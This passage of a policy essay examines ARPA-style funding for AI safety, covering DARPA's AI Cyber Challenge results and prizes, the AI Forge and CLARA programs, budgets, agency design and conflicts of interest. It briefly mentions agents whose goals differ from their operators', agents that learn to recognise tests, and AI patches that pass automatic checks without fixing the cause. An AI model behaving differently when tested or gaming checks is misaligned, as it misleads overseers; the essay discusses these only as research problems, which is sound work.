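Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The teams' own ideas explain only part of the improvement, because the two rounds used different tests and language models had improved in the meantime.

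DARPA's *AIxCC* puts the total prize money at $29.5 million. Seven small companies received $1 million each to help them compete, and the seven finalists received $2 million each. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Trail of Bits, which came second, had also won a small-company prize, so it earned $6 million overall, as much as the winner, Team Atlanta. Lacrosse, another small company's team, scored 9.6 points in the final against Team Atlanta's 392.8 and still earned $3 million. Of the 35 teams that didn't reach the final, 32 won nothing.

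AIxCC combined a prize with a staged contract. This seems sensible, because a small company might not be able to work for two years for only a chance of winning, but it means DARPA didn't pay only for success.

DARPA also says that each successful task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the final used $359,000 worth of computing and language models, and the $152 seems to come from dividing this by the number of successes. The figure covers running a finished system but excludes the prizes, the organisers' work and the two years of development. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also donated $350,000 each in model credits for the final.

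The ranking partly measured reliability. Zhang and colleagues found that fuzzing, which bombards a program with generated inputs until one makes it crash, could find 34 of the 63 flaws on its own. They think a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered, and another team lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its software. Scores don't reflect good ideas behind broken systems, but a program manager might have noticed them.

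Automatic marking also missed many faulty patches. Zhang and colleagues ran two general AI patching tools on the same flaws and had experts check every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the program crashing without fixing the cause. A prize for AI safety would need similar human checks, especially if competitors could win millions by passing the automatic tests.

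DARPA had time to correct some mistakes in the rules. In the semifinal, a team couldn't get credit for a patch unless it had first proved that the flaw existed, which was unfair to teams that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. DARPA dropped this requirement for the final. A prize for trojan scanners could work similarly, but rules for a prize on what alignment means would be much harder to write.

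### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

The most important official proposal for using the ARPA model in AI safety was for a program, not a new agency. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told DARPA to lead work on interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, which means keeping an AI system within limits even if it can't be trusted. DARPA was to work with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST.

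DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes 15 research problems, several of which would fit easily into an AI safety program. One is to build sandboxes, or sealed computing environments, that can contain an agent whose goals differ from its operator's. Another is to design tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use, even if it has learned to recognise tests. DARPA says companies neglect these problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff.

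AI Forge has a program manager, Matthew Marge, but a Governing Council chooses the projects. Marge may have a lot of influence over these decisions, but he formally has less power than a typical DARPA manager. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the company that runs the program's website, says that the council reads short proposals, invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Each winner gets 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council. In the first cycle, a project could cost at most $1.5 million, with cloud computing and access to models budgeted separately.

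The entry rules leave out many people who work on AI safety. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Each university can submit one abstract per cycle, on one problem, so a university with four strong AI safety groups has to choose between them. National laboratories and most government-sponsored research centres can't take part, which excludes three of the four organisations that tested TrojAI's detectors. Independent non-profits can join only as a university's partner.

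Universities have shown strong interest. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information in June 2026. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* showed that the first cycle had closed by late August, when the program listed no active projects. By 25 November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* described a second cycle but still listed no awards. The new problems in that cycle included controlling AI systems that do their own research.

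Sixteen months after the Action Plan, DARPA had found applicants and written two sets of problems, but no funded research was public. Some awards may have gone unannounced. Even so, this is slow for a program whose projects are supposed to last only a year, and an ordinary DARPA call might have led to signed contracts sooner.

DARPA also launched a more conventional program, CLARA, in February 2026. CLARA tries to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions by logical rules that people can check (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, DARPA will pay teams as they reach milestones and hold hackathons to test whether their systems work together. CLARA could produce safer tools for tasks such as planning supply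 chains, but it responds less directly to the Action Plan's request for control of AI agents.

### How much money is involved?

The Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, has put AI Forge's funding at $40 million. Its statement, republished in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, does not give the period this covers. The $40 million would pay for about 26 projects at the first cycle's maximum of $1.5 million each, not counting computing and administration costs.

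The table shows the latest figures available as of late November 2026. They cover different periods and mix budgets with actual spending, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Funder or program | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, all work | $4.322 billion | Fiscal year 2026 |
| ARIA, all work | £152.3 million spent | 2025–26 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million allocated | 2025–26 |
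| XAI | About $73 million | 2017–2020 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024–2027 |
| AI Forge | $40 million | Announced 2026, period not stated |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety call | About $40 million planned | 2025 |
| AIxCC prizes | $29.5 million | 2023–2025 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Total by February 2026 |

Even if DARPA spent all of AI Forge's $40 million in one year, that would be less than 1% of its budget. The American government is willing to spend far more on AI for other purposes. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a plan to use AI to speed up science, with at least 125 times AI Forge's funding.

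### What would a dedicated agency need?

XAI cost about $18 million a year. An agency with eight managers, each running a program of that size, would need about $146 million a year for research, or a little over 3% of DARPA's budget. This is probably a low estimate, because modern AI experiments can need much more computing than XAI did, but a government could clearly afford such an agency.

The agency would also need independent testers, access to frontier models, and someone ready to use the results. AI Forge tries to secure model access by bringing AI companies into the program from the start. This approach is worth copying even if AI Forge's selection process turns out to be too slow.

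An office inside DARPA would be quicker to set up than a new agency, because DARPA already has contract staff and special hiring powers. Britain's ARIA, for example, began its Safeguarded AI programme two years after Parliament passed the agency's founding Act. But a DARPA office would still serve the armed forces, and might neglect dangers that mainly affect civilians. A separate agency could choose its problems more freely.

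Recruitment might be the hardest part. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year at an AI company and the agency can pay $250,000. A four-year term would cost her $3 million, and she might also lose company shares. Some people would accept this for the chance to direct $70 million of research, but the agency would have far fewer candidates. Matching the company's salary for all eight managers would cost another $6 million a year, about 4% of the research budget. This seems worthwhile if it attracts better managers, although legislators may not like paying civil servants so much.

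The agency could also borrow staff. American law lets federal agencies take people on loan from universities and some non-profits, so a professor could join without giving up a permanent job. The law doesn't generally cover people from AI companies, who may know the most about frontier models. Supporters of the model would also point out that DARPA has often hired people early in their careers, when their salaries are lower. That could work well in AI safety, a young field where few people have long experience.

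### Conflicts of interest and political control

A manager who came from an AI company might still own its shares while deciding whether to fund a test that could delay the company's next model. Selling the shares would help, but might be difficult if the company isn't publicly traded. A professor can also have a conflict of interest, since former students and collaborators may apply for the money. Banning everyone with a connection to the field would leave few people who understood it, so advocates usually prefer that managers disclose their conflicts and that someone else make the decisions affecting their former employers.

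AI Forge has a similar problem at the level of the whole program. DARPA offers AI companies the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". The companies know a lot that would improve the program's tests, but they may also have to pass them. DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), also required universities to agree that advisers from AI companies might see their responses. An independent test and evaluation team with the final say over the tests would reduce the companies' influence while still letting them contribute.

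Politicians can also influence the research. Between August and November 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name may not change its work, but a government partner's priorities can change in the middle of a program. DARPA's director answers to the Pentagon, and Congress sets DARPA's budget every year.

ARIA has more legal protection because ministers can't use their power under its Act to dissolve it in its first ten years, though they can still cut its funding. Advocates of a safety agency could reasonably argue for similar protection and a budget fixed for several years. But no agency that spends public money can be completely independent, nor should it be, because someone has to be able to stop a bad program. Funding from several governments and charities may therefore protect the field better than trying to make one agency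 completely secure.

### What if the manager is wrong?

A program manager with a mistaken theory can do more harm in a small field than in a large one. Safeguarded AI had more than twice as much money as the Alignment Project, and its first director's ideas led ARIA to fund a lot of category theory. That may have been a good choice, but students and young researchers tend to go where there is money. If the choice was wrong, the field may have lost several years of their work on other approaches.

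Supporters of the ARPA model can reasonably reply that review panels also follow fashions, and that panel members who all trained in the same few places may all make the same mistake. A manager leaves after a few years, and a good one can drop an assumption quickly, as Dalrymple did when he agreed to cancel the machine-learning strand. A funder can also appoint several managers with rival theories and let each run a smaller program.

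Suppose an agency has $60 million to develop a deception detector, and three candidates propose different theories of how to do it. Each theory has a 30% chance of being right. With the full $60 million, a manager with the right theory has a 60% chance of success, so backing one of them gives an overall chance of 18%. Now suppose each manager gets $20 million, which cuts the chance of success with the right theory to 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

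1 − (1 − 0.30 × 0.35)³ = 28%

This assumes that the theories are independent. If all three rely on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the chance is only 22%. If $20 million is so little that even the right theory has only a 20% chance of success, splitting the money between independent theories gives a 17% chance, slightly worse than backing one manager.

Rival managers are most useful when their theories differ and a smaller program can still do serious work. Hiring three people from the same company, or three former students of the same professor, might add little. The agency would also need testers who didn't work for any of the managers, because each manager would prefer a test that suited their own theory.
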